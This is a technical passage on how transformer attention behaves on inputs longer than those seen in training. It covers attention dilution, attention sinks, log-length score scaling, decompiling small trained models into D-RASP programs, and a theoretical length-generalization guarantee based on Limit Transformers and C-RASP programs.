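If a local kernel's score falls by 0.5 for each step away from the query, the exponentials of the scores form a geometric series whose sum approaches about 2.5. The current token therefore keeps 39% of the kernel's weight, and the effective token count stays at about 4, however long the input gets.

This holds only while the score keeps falling. If it levels off at 8 below its peak, each distant key has very little weight, but together the keys more than 15 places back hold 12% of the kernel at 1,024 tokens and 52% at 8,192. LayerNorm limits how low a score can go, so in a model with a position table the score must eventually level off. Projecting a local head therefore requires calculating its scores at all the new distances, including those where its attention seems negligible.

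A slowly decaying kernel is harder to project to longer inputs. If the score falls by 0.01 per step, the effective token count is 113 at 128 tokens and levels off at 200 by about 1,024. But if the score falls with the logarithm of distance, so that the weight at distance $d$ is proportional to $1/(d+1)$, the count never levels off, rising from 34 at 1,024 tokens to 56 at 8,192. Small errors in extending the position table can therefore have a large effect on heads with slowly decaying kernels.

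With a uniform kernel, the count equals the input length $n$. The influence of any single token without a large content advantage shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, but the head's average over the input can remain stable. For example, doubling a text while keeping the same mix of words barely changes the content-weighted average of their values.

For heads that depend only weakly on content, one can estimate how stable the denominator is. Divide it by the sum of the positional exponentials, which gives $D_i = \sum_j \kappa_{ij}c_{ij}$. If the tokens were independent draws from one distribution, then for a fixed query

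$$\mathrm{Var}(D_i) \leq \frac{\mathrm{Var}(c)}{\mathrm{ETC}_i}$$

If the standard deviation of $c$ equals its mean, the denominator varies by about 10% at an effective token count of 100 and by 50% at a count of 4. Broad heads therefore have nearly constant denominators, which we can replace with a typical value. In GPT-2 small, this works fairly well for heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10. The denominators of heads 6 and 8 vary most because these heads emphasize keywords, but even their error should be at most about 25% in ordinary prose.

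Freezing the denominators turns the combined output of these six heads into a weighted sum with one contribution per token. About 100 of the 3,072 neurons in the first MLP receive a contribution above 5.0 from at least one token, and most of these neurons respond to a topic, language or sentiment. One of them adds up British spellings and subtracts American ones. Since the kernel's weights always add up to 1, this neuron should respond about as strongly to a long British text as to a short one.

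We can therefore project how attention spreads from the weights alone for local heads whose scores at distant positions are known, and for near-uniform heads that average over a predictable mix of words. The independence assumption is a weak point, because real texts stay on one subject, and a change of subject can shift the softmax denominator however long the input is.

### Attention to the first token

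In a head with an attention sink, the first token accounts for much of the denominator. Let its score be $z$ above that of ordinary keys. With no other target, the ordinary keys share

$$\frac{n-1}{e^z + n - 1}$$

of the attention. For $z = 6$, that is 24% at 128 tokens, 72% at 1,024 and 95% at 8,192. If the value vector at the first position is small, the head contributes little on short inputs but becomes much more active on long ones, without any change in its scores.

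The first token does not prevent the dilution of a target's weight either. At 8,192 tokens, adding a first token with $z = 6$ lowers the weight of a target with $m = 8$ from 0.27 to 0.26.

Heads differ in $z$, so one has to estimate it for each head. Ran-Milo and colleagues measured the sink's average share of attention as 56% in the second half of 40-token inputs. If every head were alike, that average would imply $z \approx 3.6$, and the share would fall to under 4% at 1,024 tokens. Heads with a large $z$ would keep their sink at much greater lengths than this average suggests.

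Developers can add an absorber deliberately. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes retrieval failures on very long inputs to dispersed attention and describes one such absorber, a learned constant in the softmax denominator. The constant has the same effect as a first token whose value vector is zero. When no key scores well above the constant, the head's output shrinks.

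### Multiplying the scores by log n

Dilution disappears for a large enough margin if the scores grow with the logarithm of the input length. Since $e^{m\log n} = n^m$, the target's weight becomes

$$a = \frac{n^m}{n^m + n - 1}$$

For large $n$, this approaches 1 if $m > 1$, one half if $m = 1$, and 0 if $m < 1$.

| Margin before scaling | Weight at 128 tokens | At 1,024 | At 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
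| 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

With this scaling, Chiang and Cholak's models classified the 1,000-symbol strings in their first-symbol task perfectly, whatever length they were trained on. On English-to-Vietnamese translation, with training sentences of at most 20 tokens and longer test sentences, the scaling raised the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations) from 11.4 to 12.4. It made no significant difference when training and test lengths matched.

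*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) multiplies the scores by $s\log n$, with $s$ learned for each head, which moves the threshold from 1 to $1/s$. Language models trained this way on 1,024 tokens kept a low loss up to about ten times that length, while an ordinary model's loss rose noticeably. Replacing the softmax only after training helped somewhat on long inputs but hurt performance on short ones, probably because $s$ started at 0.168. At that value, $s\log n$ is less than 1 for inputs shorter than about 385 tokens, which flattens attention.

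For an already trained model, it is safer to multiply the attention logits by $\log n/\log N$ only when the input exceeds the training length $N$. A target with margin $m$ then has a softmax numerator of $n^{m/\log N}$, so dilution disappears if $m > \log N$. This condition is almost the same as requiring the target to get at least half the attention at the training length. With $N = 1{,}024$ and $m = 8$, the scaling raises the target's weight at 8,192 tokens from 0.27 to 0.80.

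The scaling also multiplies the positional terms. In this example the factor is 1.3, so a kernel that decayed by 0.01 per step would decay by 0.013, and its effective token count would fall from 200 to 154. Any forecast for a rescaled model therefore requires recomputing the kernels with the scaling included.

Scaling the attention scores too much can stop a layer from moving information between tokens. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, study a simplified layer in which each token scores 1 with itself and $\rho$ with every other token. If the scores are multiplied by $\gamma\log n$, the layer's behavior changes at $\gamma = 1/(1-\rho)$, where the scaled margin equals $\log n$. Below this value, attention spreads evenly and the layer makes the tokens more alike, while above it each token attends only to itself.

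Another option is to replace the softmax with *α-entmax*, studied in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025). It can give low-scoring keys a weight of exactly zero, so if $k$ keys share a sufficiently high score, each keeps a weight of about $1/k$ at any length.

### Choosing the temperature by measurement

Dividing all scores by a temperature $\tau$ below 1 also sharpens attention. Chi, Fan and Rudnicky (2023) tested this on the T5 family of models in *Attention Alignment and Flexible Positional Embeddings Improve Transformer Length Extrapolation*. These models add a learned score for each range of distances between tokens, with a single score for all distances beyond about 128 tokens.

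In the encoder of Flan-T5-XL, lengthening the input from 512 to about 15,000 tokens lowered the average largest attention weight from 0.28 to 0.12 on a task of retrieving a conversation topic. The largest score in the first layer's average score distribution hardly changed (8.61 and 8.80), so the lower weight is mainly due to the number of keys. But the weight fell only 2.3-fold while the length grew 29-fold, probably because the average mixes heads that stay sharp with others that spread out almost in proportion to length. The entropy, which reflects the diffuse heads more, rose from 3.47 to 6.63, equivalent to going from 32 equally weighted keys to about 760.

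Chi and colleagues then looked for a temperature that restored either the average largest weight or the average entropy measured at 512 tokens. They compared these with a temperature set by length alone, $\tau = \log N/\log n$, which amounts to the log-length scaling described above. None of these methods changed the model's parameters. Average accuracy over three retrieval tasks was:

| Model | Original | Largest weight restored | Entropy restored | Length alone |
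|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large | 76 | 92 | 48 | 76 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 87 | 93 | 92 | 92 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 97 | 98 | 92 | 97 |

Matching the entropy lowered the temperature more and could seriously hurt performance. Setting the temperature from length alone worked well in many cases but did not improve the average for Flan-T5-Large. The best of the three methods needs a few runs on long inputs, so one can't choose its temperature from the parameters alone.

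Temperature cannot change which key scores highest, so if a wrong key does, lowering the temperature moves more attention to it. In the maximum-finding task, Veličković and colleagues lowered the temperature according to each head's entropy, which raised accuracy at 1,024 items only from 53.8% to 57.7%.

### How fast the scores should grow

The logarithm is the right rate when the competitors stay at a fixed distance below the target, but more length can also bring closer competitors. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, count the keys $N(t)$ whose scores are within $t$ of the highest, including the highest itself, and define

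$$\Lambda = \max_{t>0}\frac{\log N(t)}{t}$$

A multiplier much smaller than $\Lambda$ fails to separate the top keys, and one much larger puts nearly all attention on a single key. If all $n-1$ other keys score one unit below the top key, $\Lambda = \log n$. If this gap shrinks as inputs get longer, the multiplier has to grow faster than $\log n$.

One study tested multipliers that grow as $(\log n)^\xi$. For Qwen-7B-Chat, which was trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, the researchers searched for the value of $\xi$ that helped the model predict long texts best. They also trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2-style model with a separate learned multiplier for each context length, and fitted $\xi$ to the results.

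| Model | Best or fitted exponent | Exponent estimated from attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat, 16,384 tokens | 2.5 | 2.31–2.33 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat, 32,768 tokens | 2.0 | 1.74–1.76 |
| GPT-2-style, up to 1,024 tokens | 0.35–0.46 | 0.52–0.69 |

The standard exponent of 1 was not the best in any row. In a similar experiment, Nakanishi had found that learned multipliers closely followed $a_1\log n + a_2$. The two results may be partly compatible. Hayase and Karakida fitted a curve without the constant $a_2$, and in such a fit a positive constant makes growth look slower than logarithmic.

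A single multiplier for the whole model is also a compromise. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that heads need different amounts of scaling, as one would expect from their kernels. A local head may need none, while a head with a near-uniform kernel that must pick out one token needs a lot. *SharpDraft* (2026) separates the effect of having more keys from changes in the score gap between the top keys and the rest, and derives a scaling rule that preserves the top keys' total attention.

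Hayase and Karakida take the attention scores as given and leave open how to derive them from a model's architecture and position encoding. Much of that derivation is already possible for a first-layer head with a position table. One can compute the positional scores from the table and the query-key matrix, and get a distribution for the content scores from token frequencies, so one could estimate $N(t)$ at a longer length without running the model.

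## Following position through later layers and rewriting the model as a program

In a model with several layers, the position table affects later layers as well as the first layer's scores. Each first-layer head adds material from other positions to the residual stream, including their rows of the table. By the second layer, the token at position 40 may therefore carry a transformed copy of row 39 as well as its own row. Predicting a later head's attention on a long input requires including these copies.

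### Position vectors that heads copy forward

Leave out LayerNorm and the MLPs for now, and take a first layer with one head. Let $V_1$ be the head's value matrix combined with its output matrix, and let $a_{jk}$ be the attention that position $j$ pays to position $k$. The vector that enters the second layer at position $j$ is

$$y_j = e_j + p_j + V_1\sum_{k \leq j} a_{jk}(e_k + p_k)$$

A second-layer head with query-key matrix $M_2$ has the score $y_i^\top M_2\,y_j$. Four terms in its expansion contain only position vectors:

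$$p_i^\top M_2\,p_j + \sum_k a_{jk}\,p_i^\top M_2 V_1\,p_k + \sum_k a_{ik}\,p_k^\top V_1^\top M_2\,p_j + \sum_{k,l} a_{ik}a_{jl}\,p_k^\top V_1^\top M_2 V_1\,p_l$$

Huang, Yang and colleagues call such expressions product functions, because parameter matrices connect two parameter vectors in an inner product.

One can calculate $p_i^\top M_2 V_1\,p_k$ directly from the parameters for every pair of positions and check whether the resulting matrix has constant diagonals, as for a first-layer head. The attention weights that multiply these products are harder to predict because they usually depend on the tokens.

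If the first-layer head always attends one place back, the second term reduces to $p_i^\top M_2 V_1\,p_{j-1}$. If $M_2 V_1$ also moves each row five places along the table, the term is highest when $j - 1 + 5 = i$, so the second-layer head attends four tokens back. Someone who calculated only $p_i^\top M_2\,p_j$ would miss this pattern.

A head that attends equally to all earlier tokens copies the average of their rows. If the rows lie on a helix, the rotating parts largely cancel over many turns, while the drift averages to about half its total so far. Later heads can use this average to estimate how far into the input a token is, but not to tell neighbouring tokens apart. The average also includes any rows added to extend the table up to that point, so errors in those rows affect later positions too.

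Huang, Bakalova and colleagues found a trained model that copies a position vector so that its MLP can compare two positions. The model has one layer and two heads, and its task is to recognize strings with an even number of a's. Training shifted each input by a random offset, so the row number alone didn't show how long the string was. One head attends to the marker at the start of the input and copies its position vector to the current token. The MLP then uses this vector and the current row to work out whether the distance between them is even. Because this calculation happens inside the MLP, no attention product reveals it, and predicting what happens at a new row would require putting that row through the MLP.

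### Counting the paths

At each layer, a position vector can stay in the residual stream or pass through one of the heads. With two heads per layer, the second layer receives the original vector and a copy from each first-layer head, which makes three versions of the position information. A second-layer head can compare any version at the query with any version at the key, so its score contains nine purely positional terms, while a first-layer score contains one.

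After $L$ layers with $H$ heads each, there are $(1+H)^L$ versions. The two-layer model has nine, and GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads each, has $13^{12}$, or about 23 trillion.

Token embeddings travel along the same paths, and each MLP's output is a new starting point. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues' formula gives 22 variables and 150 lines for the complete program of a two-layer, two-head model. They usually split each MLP into a separate function for each of its inputs, which doubles the number of variables at every layer. With this splitting and four heads, each layer multiplies the number of variables by 10. Because attention compares variables in pairs, the number of lines eventually grows about a hundredfold per layer, which is why the program grows from 56 lines with one layer to over 16 million with four. The width of the vectors doesn't affect the count.

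### Positions the model builds for itself

Some position information doesn't come from the table. The start marker occurs once, so a head that attends equally to every token up to position $i$ gives it a share of $1/i$. One of the programs that Huang, Bakalova and colleagues recovered uses this share as a unit of measurement to recognize brackets nested at most four deep. The head calculates the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. The MLP allows another opening bracket only if the share of opening brackets exceeds the share of closing brackets by less than four times the start marker's share. This rule is valid at every length, but one extra opening bracket makes up a smaller share of a longer input, so the MLP has to detect smaller differences as the input grows.

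Language models may also track positions in units other than tokens. In *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, Nanda describes a few hours of exploratory work on whether GPT-2 small tracks a word's index, such as "fourth word in the sentence". Each input began with the same roughly 19 tokens, followed by seven random English words of one to three tokens each. Nanda trained a logistic regression probe, a simple classifier, to predict each word's index from the residual stream after the third layer, at the word's last token. The training and validation prompts used different words.

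Because the words varied in length, the same token position could belong to the second word in one input and the third in another. The probe could often distinguish these cases, but it was much less reliable for later words than for early ones. Nanda didn't record its overall accuracy.

This is only weak evidence that the model uses word indices. Token position still correlated with the right answer, and the probe may have detected whether a token begins with a space, which marks the start of a word. Nanda also didn't test whether removing the information changes the model's behaviour.

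Nanda suggests that a head might count from a nearby anchor, such as a full stop. In one version, the anchor has a score of 3, each token that begins with a space has a score of 1, and all other tokens get no attention. After $w$ words, the words' combined share of the attention is

$$\frac{w}{w + e^2}$$

This rises from 0.12 to 0.21 between the first and second words, but only from 0.802 to 0.808 between the thirtieth and thirty-first. Such a head could identify early words but not late ones, as in Nanda's results. If models do count this way, a long document of ordinary sentences might contain no unfamiliar word positions, while a single 200-word sentence would contain many, and the position table would not show this difference.

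### Translating the model into D-RASP

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues organize all these paths by rewriting the transformer in D-RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to its parts. A program starts with two variables. The position variable at position $i$ is a vector with one entry for each row of the table, with a 1 in entry $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The token variable is the same kind of vector, with one entry for each item in the vocabulary. Four operations act on these variables:

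| Operation | Part of the transformer | What it calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Select | One term of an attention score | $q_i^\top A\,k_j$ for a query variable $q$ and key variable $k$, or $b\,k_j$ for a key alone |
| Aggregate | The softmax and weighted average | The average of a variable, with weights from the sum of the selected scores |
| Element-wise operation | The MLP | A function of the variables at one position |
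| Project | The unembedding matrix | A variable's contribution to the score of each possible output |

The matrix $A$ comes from the original weights. If both variables are the position variable in the first layer, $A$ is $PMP^\top$, the matrix of all position scores. If the key is a position vector that a first-layer head has copied, $A$ is $PM_2V_1P^\top$. Longer paths insert more value matrices into the product.

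Aggregating the token variable gives the share of attention each vocabulary item receives, and aggregating the position variable gives the attention weights. Multiplying these results by the embedding matrices and then by $V_1$ recovers the head's exact output.

The proof that the whole translation is exact repeats this argument layer by layer. At the input, the residual stream is a linear combination of the position and token variables. If the residual stream after one layer is also a linear combination of that layer's variables, the selectors add up to the next layer's attention scores, the aggregations recover the heads' outputs, and the MLP's output becomes a new variable. For one layer with one head, the resulting program has 13 lines: four selectors, two aggregations, one MLP, five projections and a final softmax.

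### Making LayerNorm linear throughout the model

The translation follows each path separately. This requires that applying any step to a sum give the same result as applying it to each part and adding the results. LayerNorm's divisor prevents this, so Huang, Bakalova and colleagues assume that replacing each divisor with a constant won't noticeably change the model's output. The weights can then absorb the rest of LayerNorm, as in the first layer.

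Their motivation comes from fine-tuning experiments on GPT-2, in which Baroni and colleagues added a penalty that encouraged similar standard deviations at different positions. The models quickly learned to reduce the penalty. But longer fine-tuning did not close the small performance gap between models with and without LayerNorm, so LayerNorm seems to provide a lasting benefit.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues don't fine-tune the model's weights, so a successful result applies to the original model and not to a retrained version. They learn the constant divisors while pruning the program, then check whether the program's predictions match the original model's. If the match is poor, the assumption fails for that model and they cannot extract a program.

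### Pruning the program

The exact translation requires only the parameters, but the next step, pruning connections, requires running the model. The researchers give each connection a gate that training can open or close. Training penalizes open gates and any difference between the outputs of the pruned and original models. When a gate closes, a learned constant vector replaces the information that would have passed through it.

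The constant is the same at every position, so it can be used on an input of any length. The method adapted here learns a separate constant for each position, which would amount to another position table that ends at some last position.

The researchers prune in three stages so that they never have to write out the millions of lines. The first stage removes connections between whole heads and MLPs, the second removes individual paths, and the third removes individual products from the attention scores. They repeat this with different penalties and select the shortest program with a match accuracy of at least 90%. Match accuracy is the share of inputs on which the program and the model make the same prediction at every position that counted in training.

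On the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, pruning reduced both the 56-line program and the 16-million-line program to three lines. A head calculates each character's share of the string, a projection turns the shares into output scores, and the program outputs the character with the highest score.

The researchers then try to replace the remaining MLPs with simple functions from a library, such as one that leaves its input unchanged or one that keeps only the largest entry. If none reproduces the model's behaviour well enough, the original MLP stays in the program, and a person has to interpret it from examples of its inputs and outputs.

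### From a finite matrix to a rule for every length

The selectors that use position still contain finite matrices at this stage. With a 150-row table, $A$ has 150 rows and columns, and it contains no scores for a query at position 151. The method reaches unseen positions when it replaces such a matrix with a rule like

$$\text{key position} = \text{query position} - 1$$

The rule is defined at every length. Other rules in the library select the same position, a position two or three places back, every second or third position, or a special token. The researchers try them one at a time and accept a replacement if the program keeps at least 95% of the match accuracy it had after pruning.

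We can justify the rule because it reproduces the model's behaviour over the range tested, and constant diagonals in the original matrix would support it further. Neither determines what happens past the end of the table. In a 150-row table, "one place back" and "one place back, or 151 places back" give the same matrix, so extending the first rule relies on a preference for simplicity. The original model has no output past its last row, so beyond that row the rule describes a hypothetical model whose new rows continue the pattern. No extension of the table could follow the rule forever. Huang, Yang and colleagues point out that a single transformer's position vectors have a fixed width, so it could effectively distinguish only a limited number of positions even with infinitely many rows.

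Replacing the matrix can also remove information that matters on long inputs. The researchers multiply each library matrix by 10,000, so a selected key gets practically all the attention at any realistic length. A learned head might have a margin of only 8, and its target's share would then fall to one half at about 3,000 tokens. The rule would leave out this dilution, as well as any smaller peaks at long distances and irregularities near the ends of the table. Predicting when the model itself will fail therefore requires both the rule, to understand what the head does, and the original scores, to work out the input length up to which it keeps doing it.

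Match accuracy averaged 95% both before and after the replacements. But it fell below the 90% criterion for two of the published programs, from 92% to 80% for the one that solves three interleaved majority votes and from 94% to 86% for the one that counts from one number to another. For each of these tasks, the researchers also found a program with match accuracy above 90% in a model with a different architecture.

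Many programs don't need such a rule because they don't use the position variable. The programs for sorting and for finding the most frequent character depend only on tokens, so in principle they can run on inputs of any length. But the program for an even number of a's still relies on an MLP that combines two position vectors, which no library function replaced. Across all the published programs, library rules replaced 34% of the selectors, 30% of the projections and 19% of the MLPs.

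### A recovered program for copying

One model learned to copy a list of numbers in which no number occurs twice. It has two layers with one head each, and 64-entry vectors. The program recovered from it works as follows:

| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Select the position before the query | All attention goes to the previous token |
| 2 | Aggregate the tokens | Each position stores the previous token |
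| 3 | Select positions whose stored token equals the query's token | Attention goes to the token that came after an earlier copy of the query's token |
| 4 | Aggregate the tokens | The head retrieves the next token to output |
| 5 | Project the retrieved token onto the same token in the output | That token gets a high score |
| 6 | Add a constant in favour of the end marker | The model stops if it retrieves no number |

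Take the list 14, 23, 6, 9, followed by a separator. After step 2, the positions hold:

| Token | Stored token |
|---|---|
| 14 | Start marker |
| 23 | 14 |
| 6 | 23 |
| 9 | 6 |
| Separator | 9 |

At the separator, a special rule retrieves the first number, 14. Once the model has produced 14, step 3 finds the position that stores 14, which contains 23. In the same way, 23 leads to 6, and 6 leads to 9. The position that stores 9 contains the separator instead of a number, so the constant in step 6 makes the model output the end marker.

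This is a well-known mechanism called an induction head, and researchers had already proposed that transformers use it to copy such lists. The pipeline recovered it automatically. The final program matched the model on 94% of test inputs.

Only step 1 uses the position table. Step 3 uses a path product of the form $e_i^\top M_2 V_1\,e_k$, which compares the query's token with a token the first layer has copied. To predict the model's behaviour on a longer list, one can therefore check whether the first head still selects the previous token and whether the second layer's margin is large enough for the additional keys.

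The program also shows what happens when a number repeats. Suppose 6 occurs twice in the list, followed once by 9 and once by 14. Step 3 finds both places and splits the attention equally between them, so the model can't determine whether 9 or 14 comes next. The vocabulary has only 150 ordinary tokens, so any list longer than that must contain a repeat. This copying method therefore can't work at every length, although the rule in step 1 does.

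### How often the method succeeded

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained models with one, two or four layers, one, two or four heads per layer, and vectors of 16, 64 or 256 entries. The tasks were 11 algorithmic problems, such as sorting, copying and addition, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. For the formal languages, the model had to list every symbol that could come next. Training inputs had at most 50 tokens, and the researchers counted a model as generalizing if it was at least 90% accurate at lengths 101 to 150.

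They report results for the model that generalized best on each task, and for some tasks they also examined other models:

| | Tasks with a model that generalized | Decompiled | Tasks without one | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The five failures among generalizing models all involved LayerNorm, whose divisors the researchers could not replace with constants. So a model can generalize even if this method cannot find a program for it.

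The link is also imperfect when only the random seed changes. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks, the researchers chose one architecture and trained it ten times:

| Task | Models that generalized, out of 10 | Models decompiled, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 | 10 |
| Majority of 0s and 1s | 10 | 10 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 |
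| Copying with no repeated token | 7 | 7 |
| Copying with no repeated pair of tokens | 10 | 7 |
| Copying in reverse | 8 | 9 |

The two decompiled models for interleaved majorities did not generalize by this standard. Finding a program therefore does not prove that the model works on longer inputs, although the program may reproduce the model's mistakes and help explain them.

Most models that fail on longer inputs can't be decompiled, which limits the method's use for predicting failure. One intermediate version of a copying model was 99.9% accurate at the trained lengths and 81% accurate at lengths 101 to 150, but the researchers could not extract a program from it. They succeeded with the final version from the same training run, which was 99.1% accurate at the longer lengths.

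### Whether the programs predict longer behaviour

The researchers used inputs of up to 150 tokens, three times the training length, both for pruning and for testing the programs. The original model was therefore never trained on the longer inputs, but the procedure that fitted the program to it did use them. A strong match shows that a short program can describe the model over this whole range, but not that someone could have found the program from short inputs and used it to predict the model's behaviour on long ones.

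The 90% criterion also averages over inputs of all lengths. If test lengths are spread evenly from 1 to 150 tokens, a program could match the model on every input of up to 100 tokens but only 70% of longer ones, and still pass. Judging a prediction about long inputs would require a separate match accuracy for each range of lengths.

In one experiment, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues did restrict pruning to short inputs. They took six models that were at least 99.4% accurate at the trained lengths but did poorly at lengths 101 to 150, where five of them had zero accuracy. They could not decompile any of the six over the full range, but they could decompile three when they pruned and tested on inputs of at most 50 tokens. At longer lengths, LayerNorm became important and the programs no longer matched the models. So a program that is accurate on short inputs can miss the reason a model fails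 on long ones.

This experiment included only models that fail to generalize. Repeating it with models that do generalize would better test whether programs from short inputs can predict correct behaviour at unseen positions.

### Larger models and competing programs

It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues think it unlikely that a simple program could describe an entire language model, because its training data are so varied. They suggest, but did not test, that individual abilities might still have their own small programs, and induction heads in real language models make this plausible.

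MLPs could be a major obstacle. In the published programs, 88% of the MLP operations had a single input path, which makes them easier to examine, but the library could replace only 19%. For the rest, the researchers inspected sampled inputs and outputs, which gives much less certainty about inputs outside the sample than an exact rule does.

Even a program that matches the model well may not be the only valid description of it. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) cite earlier work showing that several algorithms can fit the same circuit and several circuits can fit the same algorithm. The same behaviour can also come from different calculations. Sun and Toneva built transformers that use six different methods to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some of the methods sort the list and others count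 duplicates, but all the models were at least 96% accurate.

A model's program can also change during a single training run. At one point, a model for copying lists with no repeated pair of tokens used two separate comparisons, one for each token in the pair, and added their scores. After more training, its MLP combined three tokens into a single variable before the comparison, though the model's performance stayed about the same.

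Such differences could matter on longer inputs. For brackets nested at most two deep, the recovered program gives opening and closing brackets unequal attention, yet it is perfectly accurate up to length 150. If an opening bracket has weight 1 and a closing bracket 0.99, the weighted counts of a balanced string with 100 pairs differ by 1, as if one opening bracket were unmatched. The MLP can correct for this up to a point, but Huang, Bakalova and colleagues note that unequal weights may harm performance on much longer strings. A simplified program with equal weights would make the same predictions on the tested inputs but would not reveal this risk.

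## When behaviour on short inputs settles behaviour on long ones

A recovered program describes one trained model. Huang, Yang and colleagues ask more generally which tasks a learner must get right on long inputs if it reproduces them perfectly on all short ones. Their guarantee applies to an idealized learner, not to any model that someone has actually trained, but it indicates which properties of the parameters to check.

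### The idealized learner

The theorem covers causal transformers with a position table. These transformers have no LayerNorm, and they multiply their attention scores by the logarithm of the input length. For each $n$, the learner has to choose a transformer $T_n$ whose table has $n$ rows. It knows the correct output for every input of up to $n/2$ tokens, and $T_n$ must reproduce all of these outputs exactly, at every offset. The question is whether $T_n$ is also correct on inputs of up to $n$ tokens. (The factor of two isn't essential. The argument works for any training length that keeps growing with $n$.)

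The learner can choose only transformers whose position terms are translation-invariant. For any chain of parameter matrices $M_1 \dots M_k$ that connects two position vectors,

$$p_i^\top M_1 \cdots M_k\, p_j = p_{i+\Delta}^\top M_1 \cdots M_k\, p_{j+\Delta}$$

This requirement covers the position scores of the first layer and the path products of later layers. Products with only one position vector, such as $e^\top M p_j$, must have the same value at every position. The requirement is stricter than having the same output at every offset. The model whose two heads swap roles partway along the table gives correct outputs on short inputs at every offset, but it does not belong to this class.

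Among the transformers that qualify, the learner picks one whose complexity penalty is within $1/n$ of the lowest possible. The penalty adds up the number of layers and heads, the bits of precision, the largest rank of any value matrix, the sizes of the weights and embeddings, and the term

$$\sum_{\text{heads}}\ \sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(p_j^\top M p_1\right)^2$$

Because the scores depend only on distance, the inner sum includes every distance from 0 to $n-1$ once. Accidental attention at an unseen distance, meaning a nonzero score at a distance above $n/2$, therefore raises the theory's penalty without helping to fit any training input.

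Ordinary training has no such term, but Huang, Yang and colleagues argue that the small initial position scores of wide models have a similar effect. With 256-entry vectors, 149 of these scores would add only about 0.6 to the sum.

### One object for every length

No single transformer can distinguish positions without limit, so the theory describes an algorithm for every length with a mathematical object called a Limit Transformer. It accepts inputs of any length, stores its parameters at a fixed precision, and adds a function $\phi$ to each head's score:

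$$s_{ij} = y_i^\top M\, y_j + \phi(i,j)$$

Here $y_i$ and $y_j$ are the vectors that the layer reads. The function $\phi$ replaces the direct position scores, so the position vectors can stay narrow. Limit Transformers serve only to prove statements about ordinary transformers, and nobody trains or runs them.

The theorem places two conditions on it:

- The position vectors are periodic: $p_{i+\Delta} = p_i$ for some fixed $\Delta$.
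- Each $\phi$ is local: it depends only on the distance between the two positions, and it is zero beyond some fixed distance $\tau$.

A previous-token head meets the second condition with $\phi = 1$ at distance 1 and 0 elsewhere. A model can distinguish odd positions from even ones using position vectors with $\Delta = 2$. But a head that always attends to the middle of the input so far fits neither condition, because its target moves further away as the input grows.

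According to the theorem, the following two statements are equivalent for any task:

1. A Limit Transformer that meets both conditions performs the task at every length.
2. The penalties of the learner's choices $T_1, T_2, \dots$ stay below some limit, and there is a length $N_0$ such that every $T_n$ with $n > N_0$ is correct on all inputs of up to $n$ tokens.

### Why the wrong algorithms run out

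The learner produces infinitely many transformers, but they can implement only finitely many algorithms. Periodicity leaves only $\Delta$ distinct position vectors, and locality reduces each $\phi$ to its values at $\tau + 1$ distances. The penalty limits the number of layers and heads, the precision, and the size of every parameter. Every incorrect algorithm gives a wrong output on some input, and the learner discards it once training includes that input. After finitely many such steps, only correct algorithms remain.

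Majority, the task of deciding whether a string has more a's than b's, is a simple example. Suppose a one-head model compares the total attention weight on a's with the total on b's, but gives each a a score 0.01 lower than each b. With log-length scaling, an a in a string of length $n$ gets $n^{-0.01}$ times the weight of a b. The model is correct on every string of up to 50 tokens, but wrong on 51-token strings with 26 a's and 25 b's.

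If scores have ten bits after the binary point, the smallest possible nonzero gap is about 0.001. A model with this gap makes its first error at about 350 tokens. So once training includes every string of that length, no model of this kind that scores a's lower than b's can fit all the training data. The theory needs finite precision because otherwise the gap could be arbitrarily small and the first error arbitrarily late.

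The theorem proves that $N_0$ exists but doesn't give its value. It also doesn't prove that generalization from $n/2$ to $n$ fails on every other task. For those tasks, some part of the penalty, such as the number of layers or the precision, must grow with the input length. Huang, Yang and colleagues can rule out generalization only when they allow any ratio between training and test lengths.

### Writing tasks as C-RASP programs

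Writing a C-RASP program for a task is easier than constructing a Limit Transformer for it. A C-RASP program computes true-or-false values and whole-number counts at each position. It can check which token is at a position, combine conditions with "and" and "not", count the earlier positions that satisfy a condition, add and subtract counts, and compare them. The version used here can also refer to periodic properties of a position and to fixed short distances between positions.

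The following program accepts strings that contain "ab". The right-hand column gives its values on the string "baabb":

| Line | Value at position $i$ | b, a, a, b, b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number of a's at position $i-1$ | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| 2 | Line 1 is at least 1 | no, no, yes, yes, no |
| 3 | Token $i$ is b and line 2 is true | no, no, no, yes, no |
| 4 | Number of positions up to $i$ where line 3 is true | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 |
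| 5 | Line 4 is at least 1 | no, no, no, yes, yes |

The last value is "yes", so the program accepts the string. In a transformer, a head that attends to the previous position can carry out line 1, and a head that attends equally to all earlier positions can carry out line 4.

Huang, Yang and colleagues prove that every such program has a Limit Transformer that meets both conditions, so finding a program is enough to establish the guarantee. The converse is unproven, so a task without a program could still have a suitable Limit Transformer.

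| Task | Covered by the guarantee? |
|---|---|
| Majority | Yes, by comparing two counts |
| Balanced brackets of one type | Yes, by comparing counts at every position |
| Copying a string without repeated tokens | Yes, with an induction head |
| An even number of a's and no other symbols | Yes, with position vectors of period 2 |
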